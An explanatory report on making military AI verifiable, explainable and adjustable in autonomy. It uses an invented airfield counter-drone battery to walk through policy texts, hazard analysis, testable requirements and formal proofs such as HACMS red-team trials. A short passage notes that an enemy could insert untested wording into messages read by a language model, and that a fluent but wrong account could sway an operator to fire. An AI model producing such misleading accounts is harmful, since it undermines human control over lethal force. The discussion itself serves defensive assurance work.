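# Verifiability, Explainability and Graduated Autonomy as Requirements for Military AI Systems

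## What the three requirements mean and where they come from

Verifiability, explainability and graduated autonomy are properties that governments want, under various names, in military systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). A system is verifiable if engineers can check that it meets its written specification before a unit depends on it. It is explainable if the people who operate, test or investigate it can find out why it produced a given output. It has graduated autonomy if commanders can adjust how much it does without an operator, function by function, as the situation and the evidence allow. These requirements come from American, British and NATO policy and from more than a decade of UN talks on autonomous weapons. The official texts overlap a good deal on testing and human control but much less on explanation, which is missing from two of the newest.

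### A battery that guards an airfield

Most of the difficulty shows up in a small invented example, a counter-drone battery that defends an airfield which friendly aircraft also use. Radar and cameras watch the sky, and software joins their successive detections of one object into a track, a running record of where the object is and how it moves. A neural network labels each track as drone or friendly aircraft. A gun can then fire in one of four ways:

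- **Command:** the operator picks a track and orders the gun to fire.
- **Consent:** the battery proposes a track and fires only if the operator agrees.
- **Veto:** the battery picks a track, announces it, and fires after a short delay unless the operator stops it.
- **Independent:** the battery picks a track and fires without waiting for anyone.

An autonomy level specifies how the operator and the machine divide the work for one function, and the mode is the level a particular system is set to at a given moment. The battery tracks and labels without help in all four modes, which differ only in how they divide the decision to fire between operator and machine.

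American policy classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

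In command and consent modes, the battery works as a semi-autonomous weapon. In veto mode it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and in independent mode, with nobody watching, it is an autonomous one. A "specific group" means something like one particular flight of enemy aircraft, and the directive expressly excludes a general class or type of target. An operator who consents to the three drones now crossing the fence has therefore selected targets, but if the operator consents to "any quadcopter tonight", the battery has become autonomous, whatever mode the console shows. Supervision also depends on time, because an operator in veto mode has no real power to intervene if the delay is shorter than they need to look at the screen and react.

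The semi-autonomous category also leaves the machine much influence. A weapon can find, track, identify and rank targets and time the shot, and still be semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target. In consent mode, the network's label may be nearly all the information the operator has. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it, can then make consent a formality.

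### What a neural network is, and how engineers check one

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results become the inputs to the next layer. The battery's network takes in radar returns and camera pixels and produces two scores, say 0.97 for drone and 0.03 for friendly aircraft.

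The engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but a training program sets the weights. The training data are many recorded tracks that people have labelled. The program runs the network on these tracks, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

The Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets Britain's rules for such data. Projects must keep training data apart from test data, which developers use to judge whether training has gone far enough, and from verification data, which a separate team uses for an independent check. The Ministry adds that rare classes may need more than their natural share of examples. If medical helicopters make up one flight in several hundred at the airfield, a network trained on the natural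 mix could score very well overall while mislabelling most of the medical helicopters.

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. Validation checks that the specification, and the system built to it, suit the real task. Suppose the specification sets a minimum share of friendly aircraft on normal approach that the network must label correctly. Testers can verify that the network meets this minimum, but the battery can still be unsuitable for the airfield because the specification omits damaged aircraft, which return low, slow and off the usual path. Formal verification mathematically proves that a program or network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. It is far stricter than testing, but it still depends on someone stating the right property first.

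All such results hold only within an operating envelope, meaning the place, weather, targets, traffic and jamming for which the authorities have approved the system. The British term is "operational design domain". An assurance case combines the results into a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated envelope. It must be in place before units receive the system for real operations (fielding).

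### Why learning makes each demand harder

In conventional software, engineers can trace requirements to code and back. A requirement on the whole system, such as "do not fire on friendly aircraft", is broken down into high-level software requirements, then low-level ones, then code, so a reviewer can start from any line and find the reason for it. In machine learning, the Ministry of Defence writes, this tracing often fails at the low level. No line of the battery's code describes a friendly transport, because the network's weights jointly produce the label and nobody wrote the rule they follow. The Ministry instead requires developers to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement, which shifts much of the reviewer's work from the program to the data.

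The missing rule also makes explanation harder. The Ministry accepts that it can be difficult or impossible, even for designers who understand a network's training well, to explain in human terms how it reached an individual decision. It relies on testing instead, arguing that people can know a system's overall performance and risk without being able to explain any single operation. That is reasonable for an official deciding whether to buy the battery, but it does little for an operator with one doubtful track or an investigator after the gun has hit a friendly aircraft, since both need the reason for one output. They also need an explanation with fidelity, meaning one that gives the actual cause of the output and not merely a plausible one.

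A network's errors also tend to cluster in conditions unlike those in its training data. The Ministry warns that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its approved envelope, or guarantee that it will be free of error inside it. An average error rate can hide this clustering. Suppose the battery's network mislabels one friendly aircraft in a thousand, one approach in a hundred takes place in fog, and all the errors happen in fog. The error rate in fog is then one in ten, which is the rate that matters to a squadron returning on a foggy night. Testers cannot always tell by looking which conditions will be unfamiliar to the network, because it may rely on different features of an image than a person would.

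This clustering harms graduated autonomy most. The sensible design would switch the battery from veto to consent mode in fog, but something has to detect the fog, and the network's scores may stay just as high when it is wrong. Designers can add a runtime monitor, a simple and trusted component that checks the complex one during use and overrides it when a limit is near. The monitor can only enforce limits that someone has identified and that it can measure.

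Retraining a network invalidates some of the evidence gathered so far. When the enemy introduces a new drone, engineers retrain the network with examples of it, which also changes the weights that produced the old, tested behaviour. The network may lose an old skill while it gains a new one, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. JSP 936 therefore requires tests of both existing and new behaviours after every update. The American directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data, but it also requires verification, validation and testing of any changes made after the initial operational tests. Against an enemy who alters his drones every month, a commander may have to choose between a well-tested network that is out of date and a current one with little test evidence. What operators had learned about why the old network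 erred, and in which conditions they could trust it with veto mode, also needs rechecking.

### The written demands

The Pentagon issued the first Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. The current version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when and how they use force. It permits autonomous weapons, some of them only after review by senior officials, and does not require a person to approve each shot. Weapons must undergo enough verification, validation and realistic testing to give confidence that they will function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt. They must also finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or obtain more input from the operator. For the battery, that would mean automatically stepping down from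 independent mode to consent.

The 2023 version incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Three of them are directly relevant to the battery. *Reliable* means that an AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life, which is close to the idea of an operating envelope. *Governable* means that the system is built to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. *Traceable* means that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

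Traceability does not guarantee an explanation. An auditor could have every training record for the battery's network and still not know why it labelled a particular transport as a drone. Elsewhere in the directive, the Department of Defense goes further by requiring technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This wording puts the duty to explain on personnel, so the weapon need not generate explanations itself. The interface must give operators clear feedback on the system's status, which is different from giving the reasons behind a label.

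The British text is more explicit but softer. JSP 936 uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Relevant individuals *must* appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, while models *should* include appropriate explanations of their output, along with measures of uncertainty that the various users can follow. The Ministry of Defence's cover note describes the whole document as in many ways an ideal end state, since many of the supporting tools are still in development. The Ministry regards its principles as closely aligned with NATO's Principles of Responsible Use for AI in Defence, and it supports the NATO review board drawing up a certification standard for responsible AI.

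The newest American text leaves explanation out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders an update of Directive 3000.09. It defines the four terms as follows:

| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | In the battery |
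|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Correct labels inside the approved envelope |
| Robustness | Maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | Usable labels in fog that the training data lacked |
| Steerability | The ability to shape the system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Retraining or adjusting the network so that it treats helicopters with more caution |
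| Controllability | The ability to monitor operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed | An operator who sees a bad engagement coming and stops it |

The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but it mentions neither explanation nor traceability. It requires that someone be able to monitor and correct the battery, but not that anyone be able to find out why it erred. In practice, controllability may still require some explanation, because an operator who cannot tell a good label from a bad one will not know when to correct the system.

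The American and British definitions of robustness differ. Britain's JSP 936 calls a system robust if it handles inputs outside its intended design and responds appropriately. A battery that holds fire and calls the operator when it detects an unknown aircraft would qualify. The American NSPM-11 requires the system to maintain a level of performance in conditions outside the intended ones. This standard is much harder for a learned component to meet, because its builders have the least evidence about how it behaves in those conditions.

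### The UN negotiations

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. For three years a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the "GGE on LAWS", worked on elements for a possible agreement without settling whether it would be binding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of 18 December 2025, covers predictability without naming it. It would prohibit the use of a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in attack as the law of armed conflict requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists practical ways to secure it, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. A system should not be able to change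 its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. States should also ensure, with the help of testing and training, that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, and should provide understandable interfaces. The draft does not use the words "explainable" or "traceable".

A paragraph on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability had returned by the last session of the Group of Governmental Experts, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Pakistan's case for keeping all four terms. Pakistan argued that a person can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and that this judgment is meaningful only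 if the weapon consistently behaves as anticipated. Investigating a strike afterwards, or holding an individual accountable for it, requires a system that was built to be traceable and explainable. In Pakistan's view, the four terms therefore connect the rules on human control to the rules on accountability.

Russia, speaking before Pakistan, had objected that the concepts were unclear and that agreeing to them without definitions would be a problem. It offered to help define them. The United States denied that the law of armed conflict contains any abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and proposed tests of reliability tied to the existing rules on attack. Turkey objected that absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems and wanted the word "adequately" restored. Australia and Singapore supported a qualifier of that kind at the session's next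 meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. Britain pointed out that engineers use "traceable" to mean that a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, which has little to do with tracing a weapon back to a responsible commander. It suggested referring simply to explainability.

Turkey's objection had the strongest technical basis, and adding one adverb would have resolved it. Under JSP 936, too, a system can operate reliably without entirely predictable outputs. An adverb could not have resolved the more fundamental American objection, which concerned whether understanding a weapon is a duty in its own right.

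The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer contains any of the four disputed terms. Human Rights Watch, which wants a binding treaty, blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The remaining phrase can still be read narrowly. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use.

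The convention's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide how to follow up three years of work. When it ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, it had given a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN Secretary-General had wanted concluded by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Under the consensus rule, one objector would have been enough to block it. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and urged states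 to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright.

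## Turning the requirements into statements a test can settle

To decide whether the battery meets a requirement, a tester needs to know the test conditions, the quantity to measure and the pass threshold. "Explainable" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" specify none of these. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but gives no figure for it. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) wrote *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* for the Center for Naval Analyses, the US Navy's research centre. They compared the judgment phrase with "meaningful human control", which many critics of autonomous weapons prefer, and concluded that neither could serve as a standard for analysis, writing that "we cannot measure appropriateness or meaningfulness".

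"Explainable" has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to evaluate interpretability, meaning the degree to which humans can interpret a model's decisions. Every model has some degree of interpretability, but the manual sets no minimum and does not specify who must be able to interpret the decisions or how long they get. An operator facing an approaching drone and an investigator with three months and the full logs could correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same network.

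Some vagueness is reasonable in a policy that has to cover every kind of weapon. Even "lethal autonomous weapon system" has no agreed definition in international forums, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The policy's wording can also change while a weapon is in development. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. So the people who buy and test a particular weapon have to supply the missing conditions and numbers.

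Engineers often turn requirements into testable statements badly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it grasps a tool. If they specify too much, "the arm shall not contact objects" conflicts with "the arm shall grasp the tool", and any list of objects to avoid will omit objects that someone later leaves on the bench. If they remove everything they cannot test, they are left with a top-level aim that no designer can work from. "Do not fire on friendly aircraft" is, as written, also a top-level aim.

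### Where the battery may work

The operating envelope comes first, because every later number holds only inside it. For the battery, it might be this airfield with its surveyed approach corridor, drones lighter than 25 kilograms and slower than 50 metres per second, at most six friendly aircraft within ten kilometres, visibility above 2,000 metres, and working satellite navigation. The crew or the battery must be able to measure each limit during operation, so the envelope should refer to a reading from the airfield's visibility sensor rather than to "good weather". It also needs a rule for when conditions fall outside a limit, for instance that the battery drops to consent mode when visibility falls below 2,000 metres.

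Writing requirements for the battery takes more effort than writing them for a crewed gun. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that military planners traditionally leave many assumptions unstated because people can infer them. A human gunner doesn't need to be told that a medical helicopter may land on the taxiway, but the battery's designers do. They will never get a complete list of such assumptions, because nobody knows every future scenario when the requirements are written.

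Stumborg and colleagues point out that adversaries try to push technology beyond its design parameters, and warn that a long mission can outlast the assumptions behind its risk assessment. After six months the squadron may be flying a new type of aircraft, so the battery's envelope should have a review date.

A narrow envelope is tempting because it makes everything else easier to specify, but it leaves more decisions to the operator. If fog covers the airfield one night in ten and the envelope excludes fog, an operator must approve every shot on those nights, and the enemy may choose one of them to attack.

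### Finding the hazards

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a control problem, so it can find dangers in a system even when all its parts work. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each component and what feedback the component returns. Next, they identify how each command could be unsafe, and then the scenarios that could lead to those unsafe commands.

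Take the command "fire", which the battery's software sends to the gun. STPA has four categories of unsafe command:

| How the command can be unsafe | At the airfield |
|---|---|
| Not given | A drone reaches the parked aircraft because the gun stays silent |
| Given | The gun fires at a drone while a friendly transport is behind it |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The gun fires before the operator's veto delay has run out |
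| Stopped too soon or continued too long | During a burst, the barrel follows a crossing drone and swings into the approach corridor |

A designer who considered only labelling errors would probably miss the danger of the barrel swinging during a burst. The network labelled the drone correctly, the operator agreed, and the gun was pointing in a safe direction when it opened fire. The analysis therefore adds a requirement that the software check the line of fire throughout the burst as well as at the start.

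The Department of Defense guidebook describes one trial of STPA on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. A team applied it after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before the flight tests, and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One finding was that the manoeuvre for handing control safely from the autonomy to a human might not be safe. This is a single case without a comparison team, so some of the 50 issues may have been found simply because experts took another careful look. The quality of the results also depends heavily on the analysts. STPA does not itself produce probabilities, so designers can use it to identify the risk of the swinging barrel but not to estimate how often it will happen.

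A checklist is an easier way to find hazards that other people have already thought of. Stumborg and colleagues extracted 4,641 "risk elements" from almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, national AI strategies and papers by campaigners against autonomous weapons. Removing duplicates and out-of-scope elements left 565, which they sorted into 13 groups such as command and control, human-machine teaming, audit logs and the adequacy of testing. Each element is a question that a requirements writer can turn into a contractual requirement. For example, "Can the system recognise symbols such as a Red Cross?" becomes "The system shall recognise symbols such as a Red Cross." Stumborg and colleagues see this as a way to enforce ethical principles, because a vendor who misses a contractual requirement generally does not get paid.

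Even with its grammar changed, the Red Cross requirement still needs a distance, a light level and a permitted number of misses before a test can settle it. The list also makes more of the ethical debate look testable than is, because the researchers deleted concerns that nobody could measure, test or act on. It works better as a prompt, and the researchers call its elements considerations, not requirements that every system must meet. The commander takes on any risk that the developers decide not to pay to remove.

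Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, propose asking such questions about each autonomous capability separately. The battery's tracking, labelling and firing would each have an entry listing its intended uses, known risks, interactions with the others, and what people should watch for at each stage from design to deployment. In their worked example of facial recognition for targeting, testers would ask whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, and whether it can handle disguise. The equivalent questions for the battery are whether its network can recognise a damaged transport, and whether a drone can pass for a friendly aircraft.

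### What the battery must never do

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to the Associated Press article *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The word "only" makes this what engineers call a negative requirement, a statement of what a system must not do.

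In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on undersea vehicles, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that defence programmes rarely write such prohibitions down as formal requirements. Conventional requirements list what a system must do. Nobody can list everything a learned system might do, so Fasano and Silva would add what it must not do under any conditions, such as entering a restricted area or continuing a mission with degraded sensors. Each "shall not" should trace back to a specific hazard or a legal or policy limit, and it should stay fixed when engineers retrain the network. Retraining the battery's network would still invalidate old test results, but testers would at least know which prohibitions to test again.

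Prohibitions are hard to test because testers have to show that something does not happen across a range of conditions. Fasano and Silva would use staged scenarios, deliberate faults and stress tests, but no number of clean runs can prove that the forbidden action will never occur. For some properties, engineers can rule it out with a mathematical proof or use a runtime monitor to block it. Fasano and Silva rely on such a monitor, and they would base commanders' trust on verified limits instead of explanations of individual decisions. That approach suits an undersea vehicle that is out of contact for days better than it suits the battery, whose operator has to judge individual tracks.

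The framework is also untested. The paper describes it as conceptual and applies it only to a notional vehicle. Some of its prohibitions are much easier to write than others. A restricted area is a set of coordinates, but the monitor would also have to encode rules of engagement and ethical boundaries as executable logic, and most of the difficulty is there.

### One sentence becomes three rules

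The requirement "Do not fire on friendly aircraft" can become a hard rule about the corridor, a statistical rule about everywhere else, and a rule about the operator.

The hard rule is that the gun never fires into the approach corridor. Engineers can write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time:

G(aimed into corridor → not fire)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if … then". A log could record, many times a second, whether the line of fire meets the corridor and whether the gun is firing. The rule holds if no entry shows both. If one does, nothing the battery does later can undo the violation. The rule also covers the swinging barrel, provided that "fire" means rounds leaving the gun and not just the initial command.

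The terms inside the brackets still need definitions. "Aimed into corridor" has to cover the whole path of the rounds, including those that miss the drone and fly on, with a margin for errors in the gun's measured direction. An error of one degree shifts the line of fire by about 35 metres at two kilometres. Once engineers have defined the terms, they can check the rule without knowing what any object in the sky is, because the rule does not use the network's label.

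That is a great advantage, but the rule also has drawbacks. The gun cannot fire at a drone that flies down the corridor, and an enemy who watches the airfield for long enough may work this out. The rule does not protect friendly aircraft outside the corridor. A battery that never fires also satisfies the rule, so the designers need a positive requirement as well, such as stopping a stated share of the drones that approach from other directions. They then have to check that the two requirements do not conflict.

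The statistical rule requires fewer than 1 wrong engagement in 1,000 friendly passes, at 95% confidence. The 95% means that a battery with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. The two figures determine how many trials the testers need. Before counting, the testers have to define a friendly pass, perhaps as one friendly aircraft entering and leaving the gun's range. They also have to choose a mix of passes that matches the envelope, or set separate limits for night, rain and helicopters, so that a low average error rate doesn't hide a high rate in one condition.

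"Wrong engagement" also needs a definition. Suppose that in veto mode the battery announces that it will fire on a transport and the operator stops it. Counting that announcement as a wrong engagement would measure the machine alone, whereas counting only shots would measure the machine and the operator together. If 40 friendly aircraft pass each day, a battery exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would make one wrong engagement every 25 days on average. Few commanders would accept a shot at a friendly aircraft that often. If announcements are counted instead, and operators stop nine out of ten, the battery would fire on a friendly aircraft about once every 250 days, which is still a lot. The limit is a decision about acceptable losses that no test can show to be right, so someone with the authority to make that decision should sign it.

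The nine-in-ten figure needs its own rule. It could require a qualified operator on a normal night shift, with up to eight tracks on the screen, to reject at least 90% of wrong labels within 10 seconds and no more than 5% of correct ones. Without the second percentage, an operator could pass by rejecting everything. The time limit must also leave the gun time to fire before the drone arrives. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in 10 seconds. Wrong labels should be rare in the trials, because an operator who expects one every few minutes will watch the screen more closely than an operator in a third quiet week.

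This is roughly what "explainable" and "appropriate human judgment" mean for one operator at one console. Other people need different rules. An investigator might have to reconstruct the reason for a shot from the logs within five days, and a commander might have to name, before choosing veto mode, the conditions in which the battery's approval does not apply. The operator rule does not require an explanation. A battery could pass with an excellent camera and no stated reasons, or fail despite giving elaborate ones. That seems right for the operator, whose job is to catch errors, but passing would not show that an investigator could find out why the battery fired.

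All three rules should apply to the complete battery with its crew. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. It recommends revising the measures as a programme's team learns more.

### Words that resist specification

"Friendly" describes allegiance, and no pattern of pixels or radar returns defines it. Two armies can buy the same model of quadcopter, and a captured aircraft looks the same after its capture. In a trial, testers can score the battery because they know who launched each aircraft, but the image doesn't contain that information. The network has learned only the patterns that went with the label "friendly" in its training data.

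Engineers can replace the word "friendly" with things the battery can measure, such as a valid transponder reply, a match with the flight schedule or a position in the corridor. "Do not fire on a track that has any of these" is testable, but it doesn't protect a damaged aircraft that returns early and off course with a dead transponder, and it protects an enemy who copies the signal. Verification can show that the battery obeys this rule. Validation requires people who know the airfield to judge whether the rule is close enough to "friendly".

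Proportionality is even harder to turn into a testable statement. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose that rounds that miss a drone could land in a village beyond the fence. Engineers could perhaps estimate the harm, but the advantage depends on whether the drone carries a camera or a bomb, whether the transport on the tarmac is empty or full of troops, and what the squadron has to do tomorrow. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and experienced commanders could disagree about what is excessive. The literature offers little help with writing the requirement. Stumborg and colleagues found that the documents they studied repeatedly mentioned proportionality and the law's other basic principles but only restated them.

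An engineer can still write a rule that records a judgment a person has already made, such as "never fire when rounds would land in the village". This rule has the same form as the corridor rule and is just as testable, but it will be too strict when a drone with a bomb heads for a full transport. The alternative is for a person to make the judgment at the time, with the machine as an aid. Stumborg and colleagues say this preserves human accountability, provided that nothing acts on the machine's assessment without human approval. The operator then has to give that approval within the same few seconds they have for everything else.

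### Tasks with no boundary

A general-purpose language model raises a different problem because it has no single task to specify. Suppose the airfield's staff connect one to the battery's logs and the base's messages, then ask it to summarise the night, explain why a track looked odd, draft tomorrow's flight notice, or do anything else they like. These requests have no equivalent of 1,000 friendly passes against which to measure an error rate, and nobody can list them all in an operating envelope.

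The Pentagon's test procedures are not yet ready for such systems. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, the kind of training the battery's network had, and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. However, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, the White House wants NSPM-11 to give national security agencies quick access to cutting-edge models while holding their AI to four standards, including reliability and controllability. Someone still has to turn those standards into tests for an assistant that answers any question.

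One reply is to give the model a single job. It could read incoming flight messages and fill in a form with the call sign, aircraft type, arrival time and direction of approach, while ordinary software rejects any other output. Testers could then collect several thousand real messages, have people fill in the correct form for each, and set a maximum error rate, with a lower one for missed aircraft. This would specify the task and let testers calculate error rates over a known set of messages.

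The reply is sound, but restricting the model to a form removes much of what made it useful. The form has no box for "the pilot sounds injured and may come in without lights", which an unrestricted model might have noticed and passed on. A conventional program might fill in the form nearly as well and be easier to check. The restriction also applies mainly to the output. The incoming messages are still free text, so an enemy who can insert one can try wording that nobody tested.

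Designers can also let the model write freely and restrict what its text can do. For example, they can require that the model never send a command to the gun, and engineers can largely meet that requirement by leaving the two unconnected. Unlike an error rate, this prohibition does not need a bounded task, because it applies whatever the staff ask the model. The model's text can still influence the gun through the operator, who may read a fluent but mistaken account of a track and consent to fire. To catch that, testers would have to run the operator trials with the model's text on the screen, including some accounts that are wrong.

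## Proving properties of software and neural networks

Tests only sample a system's behaviour, but for some requirements engineers can prove that no input will cause a violation. The corridor rule is a good candidate for proof because ordinary code can enforce it. The rule about friendly aircraft outside the corridor is a much worse candidate because it depends on the network's labels.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

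Suppose the battery's code blocks the gun whenever the barrel's compass bearing is greater than the corridor's lower edge and less than its upper edge. With edges at 80 and 100 degrees, the code works and would pass every test. Then the battery moves to an airfield whose corridor straddles north, from 350 to 10 degrees. No bearing is both greater than 350 and less than 10, so the code never blocks a shot. An engineer who tries to prove the rule for every bearing and every pair of edges will get stuck on this case and find the bug.

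To prove that a program meets its specification, an engineer writes the specification in formal logic, then writes a chain of steps that leads from the program's text to the specification. A proof checker, a comparatively small program, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. One invalid step makes the check fail, so nobody has to trust the engineer. The proof covers every input, but it relies on assumptions, for example that the compiler translates the program faithfully, that the processor works as documented and that the sensor correctly reports where the barrel points.

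Stronger guarantees take more work. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes methods ranging from those that take the least effort to those that take the most. Facebook's analyser Infer, among the easiest to use, checks a change to the company's code in under ten minutes but proves the absence of only two kinds of error. The most demanding method is for specialists to use interactive proof assistants to show that a program does everything its specification requires, which in 2017 was feasible for programs of up to roughly 100,000 lines.

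The best-known result of this kind is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what memory and devices each program can use. It has about 10,000 lines of C code, and its proof has about 480,000 lines. According to Fisher and colleagues, the developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct and nine more improving their proof tools. The kernel is still fast, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, against 206 for a comparable kernel without a proof. The developers also proved that seL4 can keep programs in separate partitions where they cannot interfere with each other, and that the compiled machine code preserves the meaning of the C code, so they no longer have to assume the compiler is correct.

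### A helicopter attacked from the inside

In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether proofs could protect real vehicles from hackers. Its air team experimented on a small open-source quadcopter, then transferred the results to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with up to two pilots or none.

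The programme began by giving a "red team" of professional penetration testers six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The testers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software in about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that it was free of the memory errors that many attacks exploit, and that it discarded every malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that every valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually get to the motor controller. The red team came back for six weeks, again with the full source code, and could not break in.

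In the next phase, the researchers made the test more realistic by adding an ordinary camera program running on Linux, since real vehicles nearly always contain some unproven software. They used seL4 to confine the program to its own partition. This time the red team started with administrator rights over that partition, but in six weeks they could not break out of it or disrupt the quadcopter or the helicopter. In one attack on the quadcopter in flight, they destroyed the camera program, but the flight-critical functions kept running. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) reports that rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance later attacked the helicopter in flight too, and that some subsystems failed but the aircraft stayed safe.

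The before-and-after comparison on the quadcopter is fairly weak evidence, because the original had no security at all and any competent redesign with authenticated messages would have stopped the first attack. The attack from inside the Linux partition is much stronger evidence, because the proven barrier was the only thing between the testers and the flight controls. Even so, six weeks without a break-in is not a general guarantee. DARPA also assumed that the hardware was correct, and the proofs did not cover jamming, which can stop messages from arriving.

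DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry have since adopted the tools. The Air Force planned to try such software on its Reaper drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. A supporter told the magazine that investing slightly more at the start practically eliminates debugging. That is too optimistic, because a proof cannot show that the specification is wrong. Fisher and colleagues more modestly advise writing the code and its proof together, and proving only the parts that the rest depends on.

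### Putting bounds on a network's output

A network's labels come from its weights, so a proof about the battery's code would not show that the labels are correct. Verifiers for neural networks therefore check whether all inputs in a given input region produce outputs in a given output region. The input region might be every image that differs from one recorded photograph of a transport by at most one brightness step out of 255 in each colour value of each pixel. The output region might be every pair of scores in which the score for "friendly aircraft" is higher than the score for "drone". A verifier can prove that the property holds, find a counterexample or run out of time.

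Interval propagation is the simplest method, and for a single unit it can be done by hand. Take

y = max(0, 2a − b)

with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest possible difference is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so the maximum with zero changes nothing, and *y* lies between 0.5 and 1.1. For a whole network, the verifier does this for every unit in the first layer, feeds the resulting intervals into the next layer, and continues to the output.

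These bounds are exact, but only because *a* and *b* each appear once. Intervals do not record where a number came from. If a network computes *a* − *a*, the answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts the largest *a* from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, which gives −0.2 to 0.2. In a real network, each input reaches the output along thousands of paths, so the bounds get looser with every layer. Loose bounds never lead to a false proof, because the true range always lies inside them, but they can become so wide that the verifier fails to prove a true property.

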